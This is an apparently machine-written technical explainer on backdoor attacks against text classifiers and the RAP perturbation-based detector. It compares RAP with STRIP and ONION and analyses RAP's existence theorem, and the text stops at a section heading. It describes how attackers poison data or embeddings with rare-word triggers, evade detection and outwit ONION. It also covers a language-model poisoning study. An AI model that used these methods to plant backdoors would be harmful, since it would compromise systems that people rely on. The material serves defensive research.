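# Backdoor detection in neural networks by inducing controlled output-probability shifts

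## Backdoor triggers and how detectors are scored

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network so that it gives a chosen output whenever its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a sentence, a pattern of pixels or a sentence structure. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the attack. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the attack to computer vision. In 2017, Gu and colleagues stamped a fixed pixel pattern on some training images, changed their labels, and trained a classifier that assigned any image with the pattern to the class they had chosen. Later attacks on text mostly used rare words as triggers.

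One family of defences looks for inputs that contain the trigger, often called poisoned samples, while the model is in use. The defender adds a designed perturbation to each input and measures how much the model's output probability changes. The probability should fall for clean inputs but hardly change for triggered ones, because the trigger alone determines the output. *RAP* (robustness-aware perturbations; Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to text classifiers, using a single specially trained word as the perturbation.

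### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Take a spam filter that labels each message "spam" or "not spam", and an attacker who wants it to pass any message containing the meaningless word "mb". The direct route is to poison the training data. The attacker picks some of the spam in the training set, inserts "mb" at a random place in each message, changes the label to "not spam", and trains the filter on these messages together with the untouched mail. Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

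$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\,y)] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(f(x+t^*;\theta),\,y_T)]$$

where $x$ is a message and $y$ its correct label, $t^*$ is the trigger, $y_T$ is the label the attacker wants, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error of the model's output $f$, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. The first term keeps the filter accurate on clean mail. The second pushes every message with "mb" in it towards "not spam", whatever else the message contains.

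Attackers prefer rare words as triggers because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated messages, revealing it, and later training on ordinary text would overwrite the backdoor (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*). In one of the paper's examples, inserting "cf" into a scathing film review raised a classifier's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

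An attacker who distributes a finished model can also alter its weights directly. Text models represent each word as a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Yang and colleagues changed only the trigger word's embedding, adjusting it until the model gave the attacker's label to texts containing that word. They kept the vector at its original length to make the change harder to notice. Messages without the trigger never use the altered vector, so their predictions stay exactly the same and tests on clean mail cannot reveal the change. The attacker does not need data from the task and can instead use general Wikipedia sentences with the trigger inserted.

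Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones instead of diluting it, which makes it hard to predict how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They instructed one copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name "Michael". The lists contained no German words, and a second copy fine-tuned (trained further) on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had produced for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the control prompts. Extra training steps did not explain the change, and with twenty times as many poisoned lists but no clean ones, the rate was at most 4%.

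A small image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that carried a white corner patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of some other digits. It misread 9.8% of those other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. This rose to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training set.

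Clarke and colleagues suggest that because the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned data, a model can learn to link the behaviour to the task. When clean examples of the same task are added, only the trigger explains the difference in behaviour. The pattern requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it did not hold for the smaller model Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. Still, someone who vets a suspect batch by training on it alone could approve it and end up with a backdoor after training on the full mixture.

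Five attacks recur in the experiments on RAP and competing methods:

- BadNet with a rare word (BadNet-RW) is the procedure of the spam example. The attacker poisons part of the training data with a word such as "mb", "bb" or "mn" and trains the entire model on the result.
- BadNet with a sentence (BadNet-SL) follows the same procedure with a long neutral sentence as the trigger, for instance "I have tried this place with my friends last weekend" in Yelp reviews.
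- Embedding Poisoning (EP) changes only the embedding of one trigger word. Its data-free variant, DFEP, uses general text in place of data from the task.
- RIPPLES, by Kurita and colleagues, targets models that users will fine-tune on their own data. It gives the trigger words the average embedding of ten words typical of the attacker's label, then trains with a penalty that applies whenever poisoning and fine-tuning would pull the weights in opposite directions.
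- Layer-wise poisoning (LWP), as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, describe it, adds poisoning targets at individual layers of the network in order to plant the backdoor deep inside it.

### What the defender has to work with

In *RAP*, Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the data, the weights and the training. The defender has downloaded the trained model and has a small clean validation set, enough to check that the model performs well on its task. The defender has no training data and does not know whether the model has a trigger or what it might be.

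The defender can only guess the attacker's target from the attacker's likely motive. The class that the attacker presumably targets is called the protected label. In spam filtering, this is "not spam", because a spammer gains when spam passes as legitimate mail and gains nothing from the opposite error. When the motive is less obvious, the defender can treat each class in turn as the protected label and repeat the work.

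A defender without access to the training set can't search it for poisoned examples, but can still scan the model before using it or check each input at run time. A scan gives one verdict per model, and a platform that hosts models can run it for everyone who downloads them. However, the scan has to find signs of a backdoor without any triggered inputs to examine. A run-time check can examine a triggered input when it arrives, but it adds computation to every input, and its false alarms affect ordinary users.

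Scanning has produced some evidence that backdoors exist outside the laboratory. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looks for backdoors whose trigger is a property of the text, such as its style or syntax, rather than a fixed string. With a syntactic trigger, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" might become "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The method adjusts some of a model's weights until the model gives a suspected target label to a few reference texts, then tests whether the model also gives other texts that label with unusually uniform scores.

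Zeng and colleagues ran their detector on 49 text models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and it flagged three. Two of the three made few mistakes on texts with likely triggers, so those alarms were probably false. The third, a model for detecting toxic comments, misclassified 96% of the test texts carrying one known type of trigger, a fluent continuation that a language model adds to the original text. As of April 2024, that model had over 190,000 downloads in the previous month. The researchers present the backdoor as a hypothesis, which seems right, because a flaw in training could conceivably make the model misclassify such texts without any attacker.

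### Counting the errors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label. A run-time detector has two error rates, both measured on inputs that the model classifies as the protected label. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through as clean.

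Suppose a researcher tests the backdoored spam filter on 1,000 spam messages containing "mb" and on 2,600 clean messages, some spam and some not. The detector examines only the messages that the filter labels "not spam".

| Test messages | Filter says "not spam" | Detector flags | Detector passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 triggered | 980 | 931 | 49 |
| 2,600 clean | 2,000 | 20 | 1,980 |

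The ASR is 980/1,000, or 98%. The FAR is 49/980, or 5%, and the FRR is 20/2,000, or 1%. The FAR excludes the 20 triggered messages that the filter blocked anyway, because the attack failed on them. In a test on spoken commands, Gao, Kim and colleagues (*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, 2019) found that many of the triggered inputs their detector missed had also failed to fool the model. Excluding these inputs lowered the FAR from 5.30% to 3.55%.

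A low FRR can still mean many false alarms. If 100,000 legitimate messages and ten triggered ones arrive in a day, the detector in the example flags about 1,000 legitimate messages along with nine or ten triggered ones, so more than 99% of what it flags is harmless. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged message.

The defender can choose the FRR but not the FAR. Gao and colleagues score 2,000 clean inputs and, for an FRR of 1%, set the threshold at the 20th-lowest score. Any input that scores at or below the threshold counts as triggered. The FRR on new inputs may differ slightly from this preset value. Measuring the FAR requires triggered inputs, so in practice researchers measure it on backdoors they have planted themselves. Papers therefore fix the FRR on clean data, often at 1% or 5%, and compare detectors by their FAR. Lowering the FRR lets more triggered inputs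 through. On film reviews, the FAR of Gao and colleagues' detector rose from 0.65% to 19.9% as they cut the FRR from 5% to 0.5%.

### Two earlier run-time tests

That detector was the text version of STRIP, which rests on the same observation as RAP: changing the rest of an input does little as long as the trigger survives. The original *STRIP* (2019) handled images by laying other images over the input. For text, Gao and colleagues make $N$ copies of the input, 100 in their tests, and in each copy replace a random 70% of the words with important words from other texts. When there are only two classes they draw the replacements from texts of the opposite class, which makes the disturbance stronger. The model classifies every copy, and for copy $n$ the detector computes the entropy of the output,

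$$h_n = \sum_{c} p_{n,c}\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p_{n,c}}$$

where $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. The input's score is the average of $h_n$ over all $N$ copies. With two classes, a copy that the model rates 50/50 contributes 1 and a copy that it rates 99/1 contributes about 0.08. Low entropy means that the model stayed sure of itself while most of the text changed, and the detector flags the input. The score averages the uncertainty within each copy. It does not count how often the predicted label switches between copies, so a clean text whose copies land confidently in different classes would also score low.

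STRIP works only if the trigger survives word replacement. Gao and colleagues inserted seven trigger words into 100-word reviews, and at least one survives in more than nine out of ten copies. A single trigger word such as "mb" survives in only three out of ten, and the other copies look like clean text. In *RAP*, Yang and colleagues point out this weakness and report that the best share of words to replace ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the dataset and the attack. A defender who has never seen the trigger has no good way to choose this share.

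*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, detects out-of-place words without using the classifier's probabilities. It uses the language model GPT-2 to compute the text's perplexity $p_0$, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity $p_i$ of the remaining text. The suspicion score of word $i$ is $f_i = p_0 - p_i$. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they can without hurting accuracy on a validation set.

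In one example, ONION removed the trigger "mn" from a film review, along with the harmless word "screen" by mistake, and the backdoor did not activate. ONION removed the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered sentences, and the attack succeeded on 18% of those 690. The attack succeeded on all of the other 222, no matter how many harmless words ONION removed.

ONION cleans inputs instead of flagging them, so comparing it with a detector requires a rule for what counts as a detection or a false alarm. In *RAP*, Yang and colleagues count a detection when the classifier no longer assigns the protected label to the cleaned text. They count a false alarm when the classifier correctly assigned the protected label to a text with no trigger but misclassifies it after cleaning.

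ONION has trouble detecting a trigger that reads naturally, because deleting one word from a fluent sentence barely changes the perplexity. Newer attacks exploit this weakness. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that in tests on news articles, the attacks Sleeper and Paraesthesia still succeeded on at least 98% of triggered inputs after ONION had cleaned them, while the success rate of a third attack, CBA, fell to between 26% and 50%.

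STRIP and ONION are also slow. With the 20 copies that Yang and colleagues use, STRIP runs the classifier 21 times per input, compared with twice for RAP. ONION needs about 200 perplexity calculations for a 200-word review.

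## RAP: training a word to lower confidence by a set amount

The same change to a text can affect a backdoored model's output much less when the text contains the trigger. Yang and colleagues describe a film-review classifier with the trigger "cf". Adding "It was terrible!" to a clean positive review greatly lowers the probability of the label "positive". Adding it to a negative review that contains "cf", which the classifier also labels positive, hardly changes that probability. RAP exploits this difference, called the robustness gap, with a single word that the defender trains to lower the model's confidence on clean inputs by a moderate amount.

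### Where the robustness gap comes from

Because the trigger always comes with the same label in the attacker's training data, the model learns to disregard the rest of the text whenever the trigger is present. In *RAP*, Yang and colleagues make this argument formally by comparing backdoor training with adversarial training, a method of making models robust by training them on inputs altered to cause errors. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write adversarial training as

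$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each example $x$ with label $y$, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation $\delta$ in the set $S$ of small allowed changes can cause. The outer minimum adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. If this worst-case loss is close to zero, no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify that example.

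Backdoor training minimises an average instead: the mean loss over all texts $x$ that contain the trigger $t^*$, where $y_T$ is the attacker's label. Yang and colleagues replace this average with the worst case:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\mathcal{L}(f(x+t^*;\theta),\,y_T)]\;\;\longrightarrow\;\;\max_{x}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x+t^*;\theta),\,y_T)$$

The new term has the form of adversarial training on a single example, the trigger with the label $y_T$. The surrounding text $x$ acts as the perturbation $\delta$, though it is an entire message rather than a small change. A model that minimises this term predicts the attacker's label whatever text surrounds the trigger. Adding a word to a triggered input only changes the surrounding text, so the output should stay the same.

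Yang and colleagues justify the replacement by noting that attackers aim for perfect success. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) state in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that such a step is safe if some setting of the weights brings the loss to zero on every example, because minimising the average and minimising the maximum then have the same solutions. Solutions that only come close to zero loss can be very different. Suppose a backdoor works on 9,900 of 10,000 triggered messages, and count each failure as a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.01, but the maximum is 1. Only an average below 1/10,000 would guarantee that no message fails. The same weights must also keep the model accurate on clean inputs.

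The attacks in *RAP* meet this condition better on some datasets than on others. On Amazon reviews, the attack success rate was between 99.97% and 100%. On IMDB film reviews it was about 96.3%, so roughly one triggered review in 27 kept its correct label. Three different attacks came within 0.05 percentage points of one another on IMDB, which suggests a common cause, possibly review length. IMDB reviews average 229 words, but some are much longer, and the classifier, BERT, cuts off anything beyond 512 word pieces, which may have removed some of the triggers. In the Embedding Poisoning experiments, where Yang and colleagues inserted one trigger for every 100 words, the success rate on IMDB was about 99.2%. That fits the explanation, although repeating the trigger may also have strengthened its effect.

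Even a backdoor that works on every text the attacker trained on could fail on some unusual kind of text. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found a similar failure in BERT after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They divided the sentence pairs into six groups by the correct answer and by whether a negation word such as "never" appeared. On the training pairs, accuracy was 99.9% even in the worst group. On new pairs, it was 82.5% on average but only 65.7% in the worst group. The comparison with adversarial training is therefore approximate, and how well it holds for a given model has to be measured.

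RAP can tolerate some failures, because a triggered message that the spam filter blocks anyway never reaches the detector. The probability only needs to stay nearly constant on the triggered inputs that get through.

### The random-word experiment

Yang and colleagues tested how completely a trigger can dominate the text around it by inserting one into meaningless text. They backdoored classifiers of Amazon reviews with BadNet and with Embedding Poisoning, using "cf" as the trigger and "positive" as the attacker's label. They built 20,000 artificial texts of 200 words each, either from Wikipedia sentences or from random words, and inserted "cf" into them. The table gives the share of these texts that the classifiers labelled positive, averaged over five random seeds.

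| Text around the trigger | BadNet | Embedding Poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Wikipedia sentences | 99.84% | 99.99% |
| Random words | 99.56% | 99.98% |

In the worst case, the trigger failed on fewer than one text in 200. Yang and colleagues conclude that extra words affect neither the predicted label nor the output probabilities of a triggered input. The experiment supports the claim about labels better than the claim about probabilities, because it counts only labels. If extra words lowered a triggered text's probability from 0.99 to 0.60, the attack would still count as a success, but RAP would classify the text as clean. The extra words were also random, whereas the defender trains the RAP word to lower the probability. Without a figure for random words that lack the trigger, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from a general tendency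 to predict "positive".

High confidence alone could produce part of the gap. A classifier with two labels in effect computes a score $s$ and converts it into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which flattens out as it approaches 1. Suppose a clean review scores 3, a triggered review scores 7, and an added word lowers both scores by 1.5. The clean review's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.82, while the triggered review's falls only from 0.999 to 0.996. The first drop is about 40 times the second. The probability of a clean review that scored 7 would also hardly change, so a detector could mistake that review for a triggered one.

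The size of the gap also depends on how the attacker trained the model. In the Embedding Poisoning experiments, Yang and colleagues trained one trigger on film-review extracts averaging 10 words. It succeeded on only 73% of Amazon reviews, which average 78 words. A trigger trained on 300-word Wikipedia passages succeeded on 99.94%. They found that the training texts should be at least as long as the texts under attack. A trigger trained on short texts can fail on long ones, which weakens RAP's premise but also weakens the attack.

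An attacker who knows about RAP could also narrow the gap by using adversarial training to make clean inputs resist perturbations as poisoned ones do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a defence against it to future work.

### Training the RAP word

The defender needs a perturbation that lowers the protected label's probability by a moderate amount on practically every clean input of that class. RAP obtains one by borrowing the technique of Embedding Poisoning:

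1. The defender chooses a rare word and freezes every weight in the model except that word's embedding.
2. The model classifies clean validation examples of the protected label, and the defender records the probability that it gives to this label.
3. The defender inserts the RAP word at the start of each example, where the model cannot cut it off, and records the probability again.
4. An optimiser adjusts the embedding so that the difference between the two probabilities moves towards the desired range.
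5. The defender repeats steps 3 and 4 over the validation set several times.

In the version of BERT that Yang and colleagues use, an embedding is 768 of the model's roughly 110 million numbers. They assume that the validation set is too small to retrain the model, but it is large enough to adjust one vector. As in Embedding Poisoning, the change does not affect texts without the word.

The OpenBackdoor software toolkit includes RAP, and its documentation, *Defender*, lists the default settings as the word "cf", five passes through the data, batches of 32 examples and a learning rate of 0.01. Researchers also often use "cf" as a trigger when they test attacks, so the defender could accidentally pick the attacker's word. Training would then overwrite the trigger's embedding, which would disable a backdoor made by Embedding Poisoning. The effect is harder to predict if the attacker also trained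 the model's other weights.

To set the size of the change, RAP uses a loss with a lower and an upper bound. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the protected label for text $x$, let $\hat t$ be the RAP word, and let $\Delta(x) = p(x) - p(x+\hat t)$ be the probability drop. Training minimises

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}^T}\Big\{\lambda\,\big[c_{\text{low}}-\Delta(x)\big]^+ \;+\;\big[\Delta(x)-c_{\text{up}}\big]^+\Big\}$$

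where $\mathcal{D}^T$ is the set of clean examples of the protected label and $[z]^+$ means $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises a drop smaller than the lower bound $c_{\text{low}}$, by the amount of the shortfall. The second term penalises a drop larger than the upper bound $c_{\text{up}}$, by the amount of the excess. The factor $\lambda$, normally 1, sets how much a shortfall counts relative to an excess.

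In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues set the bounds at 0.1 and 0.3. The table shows the loss for three possible effects of the RAP word on a legitimate message that the spam filter gives a 0.95 probability of being "not spam".

| Probability with the RAP word | Probability drop | Shortfall below 0.1 | Excess above 0.3 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
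| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only $p(x+\hat t)$ depends on the embedding $e$ of the RAP word, because the original text does not contain it. The gradient of one example's loss with respect to $e$, which determines how training changes the embedding, is therefore

$$\nabla_e L = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\nabla_e\, p(x+\hat t) & \text{if } \Delta(x)<c_{\text{low}}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } c_{\text{low}}<\Delta(x)<c_{\text{up}}\\[2pt] -\nabla_e\, p(x+\hat t) & \text{if } \Delta(x)>c_{\text{up}}\end{cases}$$

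Each training step moves $e$ against the average of these gradients over a batch. An example with a drop of 0.02 pushes the embedding towards causing a larger drop, and one with a drop of 0.50 pushes it towards causing a smaller one. A drop of 0.20 is within the bounds and gives a gradient of zero, so the embedding stops changing once all the examples are within the bounds.

RAP's defender has no triggered inputs, so the loss can't include a third term that penalises any drop in their probability. The upper bound on the drop for clean inputs serves as a substitute. It keeps the perturbation mild, in the hope that it will be too weak to overcome the trigger. A clean message that starts at 0.95 can lose at most 0.95. Once the RAP word has removed most of that, making the word stronger can hardly lower the clean message's probability any further, but it can still lower a triggered message's,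 so the difference between the two shrinks.

The substitute is indirect because no part of the loss measures how the RAP word affects a triggered input. If the robustness gap is small, the defender can train a word that satisfies both bounds but still fails to separate triggered inputs from clean ones. Yang and colleagues also prove that a separating perturbation exists under certain conditions.

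### Setting the threshold and testing an input

RAP's loss is an average, so even when it is low, confidence on some clean inputs may still drop by less than $c_{\text{low}}$ after training. The defender therefore sets the detection threshold from the drops that the trained word causes, rather than using $c_{\text{low}}$. As with STRIP, the threshold is a low percentile of the scores of clean examples. For a false rejection rate of 1%, it is the first percentile of the drops on the protected label's validation examples.

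Suppose the spam filter's defender has 1,000 legitimate validation messages. At a false rejection rate of 1%, ten of them can have confidence drops below the threshold, so the threshold belongs between the tenth and eleventh smallest drops. If those two drops are 0.058 and 0.062, the defender can set the threshold at 0.06.

The filter labels two new messages "not spam". The first is clean, and the filter gives that label a probability of 0.97. When the detector inserts the RAP word and runs the filter again, the probability falls to 0.78. This drop of 0.19 is above the 0.06 threshold, so the message passes. The second is spam containing the trigger "mb", and its "not spam" probability is 0.99. Adding the RAP word lowers this to 0.985. The drop of 0.005 is below the threshold, so the detector flags the message.

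The detector makes errors when a clean message loses too little confidence or a triggered message loses too much. If confidence on a clean message fell from 0.97 to 0.93, the drop would be only 0.04, and the detector would wrongly flag the message. If confidence on a triggered message fell from 0.99 to 0.90, the drop would be 0.09, and the message would pass as clean.

In this example the threshold is below $c_{\text{low}}$, which was 0.1. If another 25 validation messages had drops between 0.06 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 would flag 35 of the 1,000 and raise the false rejection rate to 3.5%. The threshold can also be above $c_{\text{low}}$. If training brought nearly all the drops above 0.12, the first percentile would be about 0.12, and the detector could catch triggered messages with drops as large as 0.11.

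Sometimes the first percentile is negative, meaning the RAP word made the model more confident about at least 1% of the clean examples. A triggered input whose probability did not change would then pass, because its drop of zero is above the threshold. Yang and colleagues advise increasing $\lambda$ and retraining until the threshold is positive. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes drops that are too small more heavily than drops that are too large, so training concentrates on the clean inputs whose probability the word lowers too little.

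When setting the threshold, the defender should leave out legitimate messages that the model classifies as spam, because the detector never examines them. If the filter gives a legitimate message a probability of only 0.03 of being "not spam", the RAP word cannot lower that probability by more than 0.03. A few dozen such messages among the 1,000 would pull the first percentile of the drops down towards zero.

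Only ten of the 1,000 validation messages fall below the threshold, so chance alone can put the false rejection rate on new messages between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The defender also usually trains the RAP word on the same examples used to set the threshold, and the word may work slightly better on them than on new messages. In the main tests by Yang and colleagues, the false rejection rate on new texts ranged from 0.73% to 1.61% when the preset rate was 1%.

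### Why a universal adversarial trigger does not serve

Before RAP, researchers knew how to find words that lower a classifier's confidence on almost any input. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short sequences of words that make a model give a chosen wrong label. These sequences exploit weaknesses that a model acquires in ordinary training, so despite the name, they are not backdoor triggers, which an attacker plants.

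The search looks for the sequence $a$ that minimises $\mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y, f(a+x))]$, the average loss for the wrong label $\tilde y$ when $a$ comes before the text $x$. It starts from a neutral sequence such as "the the the" and computes the gradient $\nabla_e\mathcal{L}$ of the loss with respect to each word's embedding $e$. Replacing that word with one whose embedding is $e'$ would change the loss by approximately $(e'-e)^{\top}\nabla_e\mathcal{L}$. The algorithm ranks the whole vocabulary by this estimate, tries the best candidates on a batch of texts, keeps those with the lowest loss and repeats.

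For a film-review classifier, the search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Placing these words before positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell to 46% with a single word and to 13% with ten.

Such a sequence could be the perturbation in a detector, but its objective is unsuitable because it rewards every further loss of confidence, with no upper bound like RAP's. In *RAP*, Yang and colleagues warn that a sequence strong enough to flip predictions on clean inputs may also do so on triggered ones, which would narrow or eliminate the gap between them.

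The objective also sets no minimum drop in confidence for an individual text. With "zoning tapping fiennes" added, 29.1% of positive reviews still received the correct label, and some of them may have lost very little confidence. If confidence barely dropped on more than 1% of clean inputs, the threshold for a 1% false rejection rate would be close to zero, and many triggered inputs would lose more confidence than that and go undetected.

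Replacing the objective with RAP's two-sided loss would address both problems, but the search would still be limited to vocabulary words, whose embeddings are fixed. Yang and colleagues report that with the usual search it was very hard, and sometimes impossible, to find a single word that lowered the model's confidence in all clean inputs by a controlled amount. They give no figures for these attempts. Training the embedding removes this limit because the vector can take values that belong to no existing word. An attacker who can only submit text can't change the embedding, but the defender has a copy of the model and can edit it.

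## RAP's existence theorem and its assumptions

RAP's training never measures how the RAP word affects triggered inputs, so the defender needs another reason to expect the word to lower the model's confidence less on them than on clean inputs. Theorem 1 by Yang and colleagues provides one. Under certain conditions, if a small enough perturbation lowers the protected label's probability by at least $\delta$ on every clean input of that class, it lowers that probability by less than $\delta$ on every triggered input. A detection threshold of $\delta$ would then separate the two groups without error.

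### Statement of the theorem

The theorem covers classifiers with two labels, such as the spam filter with "not spam" as the protected label. In the theorem, a message is a vector, for example the embeddings of its words placed end to end, and the trigger $t^*$ and the perturbation $\hat t$ are vectors added to it. As before, $p(x)$ is the probability of "not spam". The gradient $\nabla p(x)$ points in the direction in which this probability rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise.

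Yang and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The filter classifies all clean mail correctly. Every legitimate message has $p(x)\ge\sigma_1>\tfrac12$, and every clean spam message has $p(x)\le\sigma_2<\tfrac12$.
- The trigger works on every input that the filter would otherwise call spam. Whenever $p(x)\le\tfrac12$, $p(x+t^*)>\tfrac12$.

They then define

$$a=\sup_{x}\,p(x+t^*)-\tfrac14,\qquad b=\frac{\tfrac12-\sigma_2}{2G},\qquad G=\sup_{x}\,\|\nabla p(x)\|_2$$

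where $x$ ranges over the clean spam messages and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. The last quantity, $\sigma(\delta)$, is the length of the shortest perturbation that takes $\delta$ from the legitimate message it affects least. If

$$\frac{2a\,\sigma(\delta)}{b}<\delta$$

then for every legitimate message $x_1$ and every spam message $x_2$,

$$p(x_2+t^*)-p(x_2+t^*+\hat t)\;<\;\delta\;\le\;p(x_1)-p(x_1+\hat t).$$

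The condition does not involve $\sigma_1$, so the filter's confidence about legitimate mail does not matter as long as the filter classifies that mail correctly.

### The proof

The main idea is that if a triggered message's probability stays above one half throughout a neighbourhood, it cannot have a steep gradient there, because following the slope downhill would take it below one half.

1. Take a clean spam message $x_2$ and change it by a vector of length at most $b$. To a first-order (straight-line) approximation, $p$ rises by at most $Gb$. The proof allows twice as much, to cover the curvature that a straight line misses. Since $2Gb=\tfrac12-\sigma_2$, the probability is still at most $\tfrac12$.
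2. The trigger therefore works on every point within distance $b$ of $x_2$, so $p$ stays above $\tfrac12$ everywhere within distance $b$ of the triggered message $x_2+t^*$.
3. The gradient at $x_2+t^*$ then has length at most $a/b$. If it were longer, moving a distance $b$ straight downhill would lower $p$ by more than $a$, to first order. Since $p$ starts at no more than $a+\tfrac14$, it would end below $\tfrac14$. That contradicts step 2 unless curvature adds back more than $\tfrac14$.
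4. A perturbation of length $\sigma(\delta)$ lowers $p$ on the triggered message by at most $a\,\sigma(\delta)/b$ to first order. The proof doubles this again for curvature, and the theorem's condition makes the result smaller than $\delta$. Every legitimate message loses at least $\delta$ by the definition of $\sigma(\delta)$.

### A numerical example

Suppose that the trigger raises the probability of "not spam" to at most 0.99, that no clean spam message scores above 0.05, and that the gradient at clean spam messages is never longer than 1. Then $a=0.99-0.25=0.74$ and $b=0.45/2=0.225$. For $\delta=0.1$, the condition becomes

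$$\sigma(0.1)<\frac{0.1\times0.225}{2\times0.74}\approx0.015.$$

Some perturbation shorter than 0.015 would have to lower the output probability by at least 0.1 for every legitimate message. The table shows how changing one number affects the 0.015 limit.

| Case | $a$ | $b$ | Limit on the perturbation's length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 0.74 | 0.225 | 0.015 |
| One clean spam message scores 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.025 | 0.0017 |
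| Gradient never longer than 0.01 | 0.74 | 22.5 | 1.5 |
| Triggered messages score at most 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.032 |

The theorem depends on the worst case, so a single ambiguous spam message cuts the limit to a ninth of its value. If the filter misclassifies even one clean spam message, $\sigma_2$ exceeds one half, $b$ becomes negative and the theorem no longer applies. The backdoored classifiers of IMDB film reviews in *RAP* were about 93% accurate on clean reviews, so the theorem can apply at most to the reviews that a classifier gets right.

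### Inserting a word is not a small change

A length of 0.015 is tiny compared with a word embedding. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that BERT's word embeddings have an average length of 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.45 for the rarest group examined. The average distance from a word to its three nearest neighbours ranged from 0.77 to 1.30. Swapping a word for even a close neighbour therefore usually changes the embedding by at least 50 times as much as the example allows.

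However, the limit depends on the assumed gradient, and with a maximum gradient of 0.01 an entire rare word would fit. Yang and colleagues do not estimate the gradient, and BERT's design gives no convenient bound. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the gradient of standard attention, which BERT uses to combine information from different words, has no upper limit across all possible inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that bounds exist for limited regions but grow with the length of the text and the size of its vectors. Real messages have limited length and a fixed vocabulary, so a largest gradient exists for them, but it could be far above 1.

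Inserting the RAP word also differs from adding to the combined vector, because placing it at the start of a message moves every other word along by one position and so changes nearly every part of that vector. A defender could avoid this by comparing a version of the message that starts with a neutral word to one that starts with the RAP word, since only one embedding would differ. RAP instead compares the message with and without an extra word, and the theorem does not cover the effect of the insertion itself.

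Small changes also tend to grow inside the network. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced single words in 500 texts with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, choosing the replacements that changed the input least. In a BERT model trained to classify IMDB reviews, the average difference between the original and altered texts grew through the layers until the last one. This growth makes a straight-line estimate from the input to the output less trustworthy, although the final effect could still be small, since they measured the model's internal vectors rather than its output probabilities.

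### The allowance for curvature can be too small

The proof assumes that the true change in probability is at most twice the first-order estimate. An ordinary classifier can violate this. Suppose a filter's input is a single score $s$, with $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, and all clean spam scores $-2.94$. Then $p=0.05$, the gradient is 0.0475, and the formula gives $b=4.74$. Raising the score by 4.74 brings $p$ to 0.86, although by step 1 it should be at most one half. The bound fails because the curve becomes about five times steeper as $p$ rises to one half.

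Theorem 1 does not limit how quickly the gradient can change, and adding a strict enough limit would repair the proof. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, a straight-line estimate over a distance $r$ is off by at most $Mr^2/2$. In the numerical example, step 1 leaves room for an error of 0.225 and step 3 for an error of 0.25, so the whole argument holds if $M$ is at most about 8.9.

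Without a limit on how quickly the probability can change, a triggered message's probability could fall from 0.99 to 0.60 over a very short distance and then level off. The trigger would still work everywhere nearby, as the theorem assumes, but the drop would be large enough for RAP to classify the message as clean.

### Does the trigger work on every nearby input?

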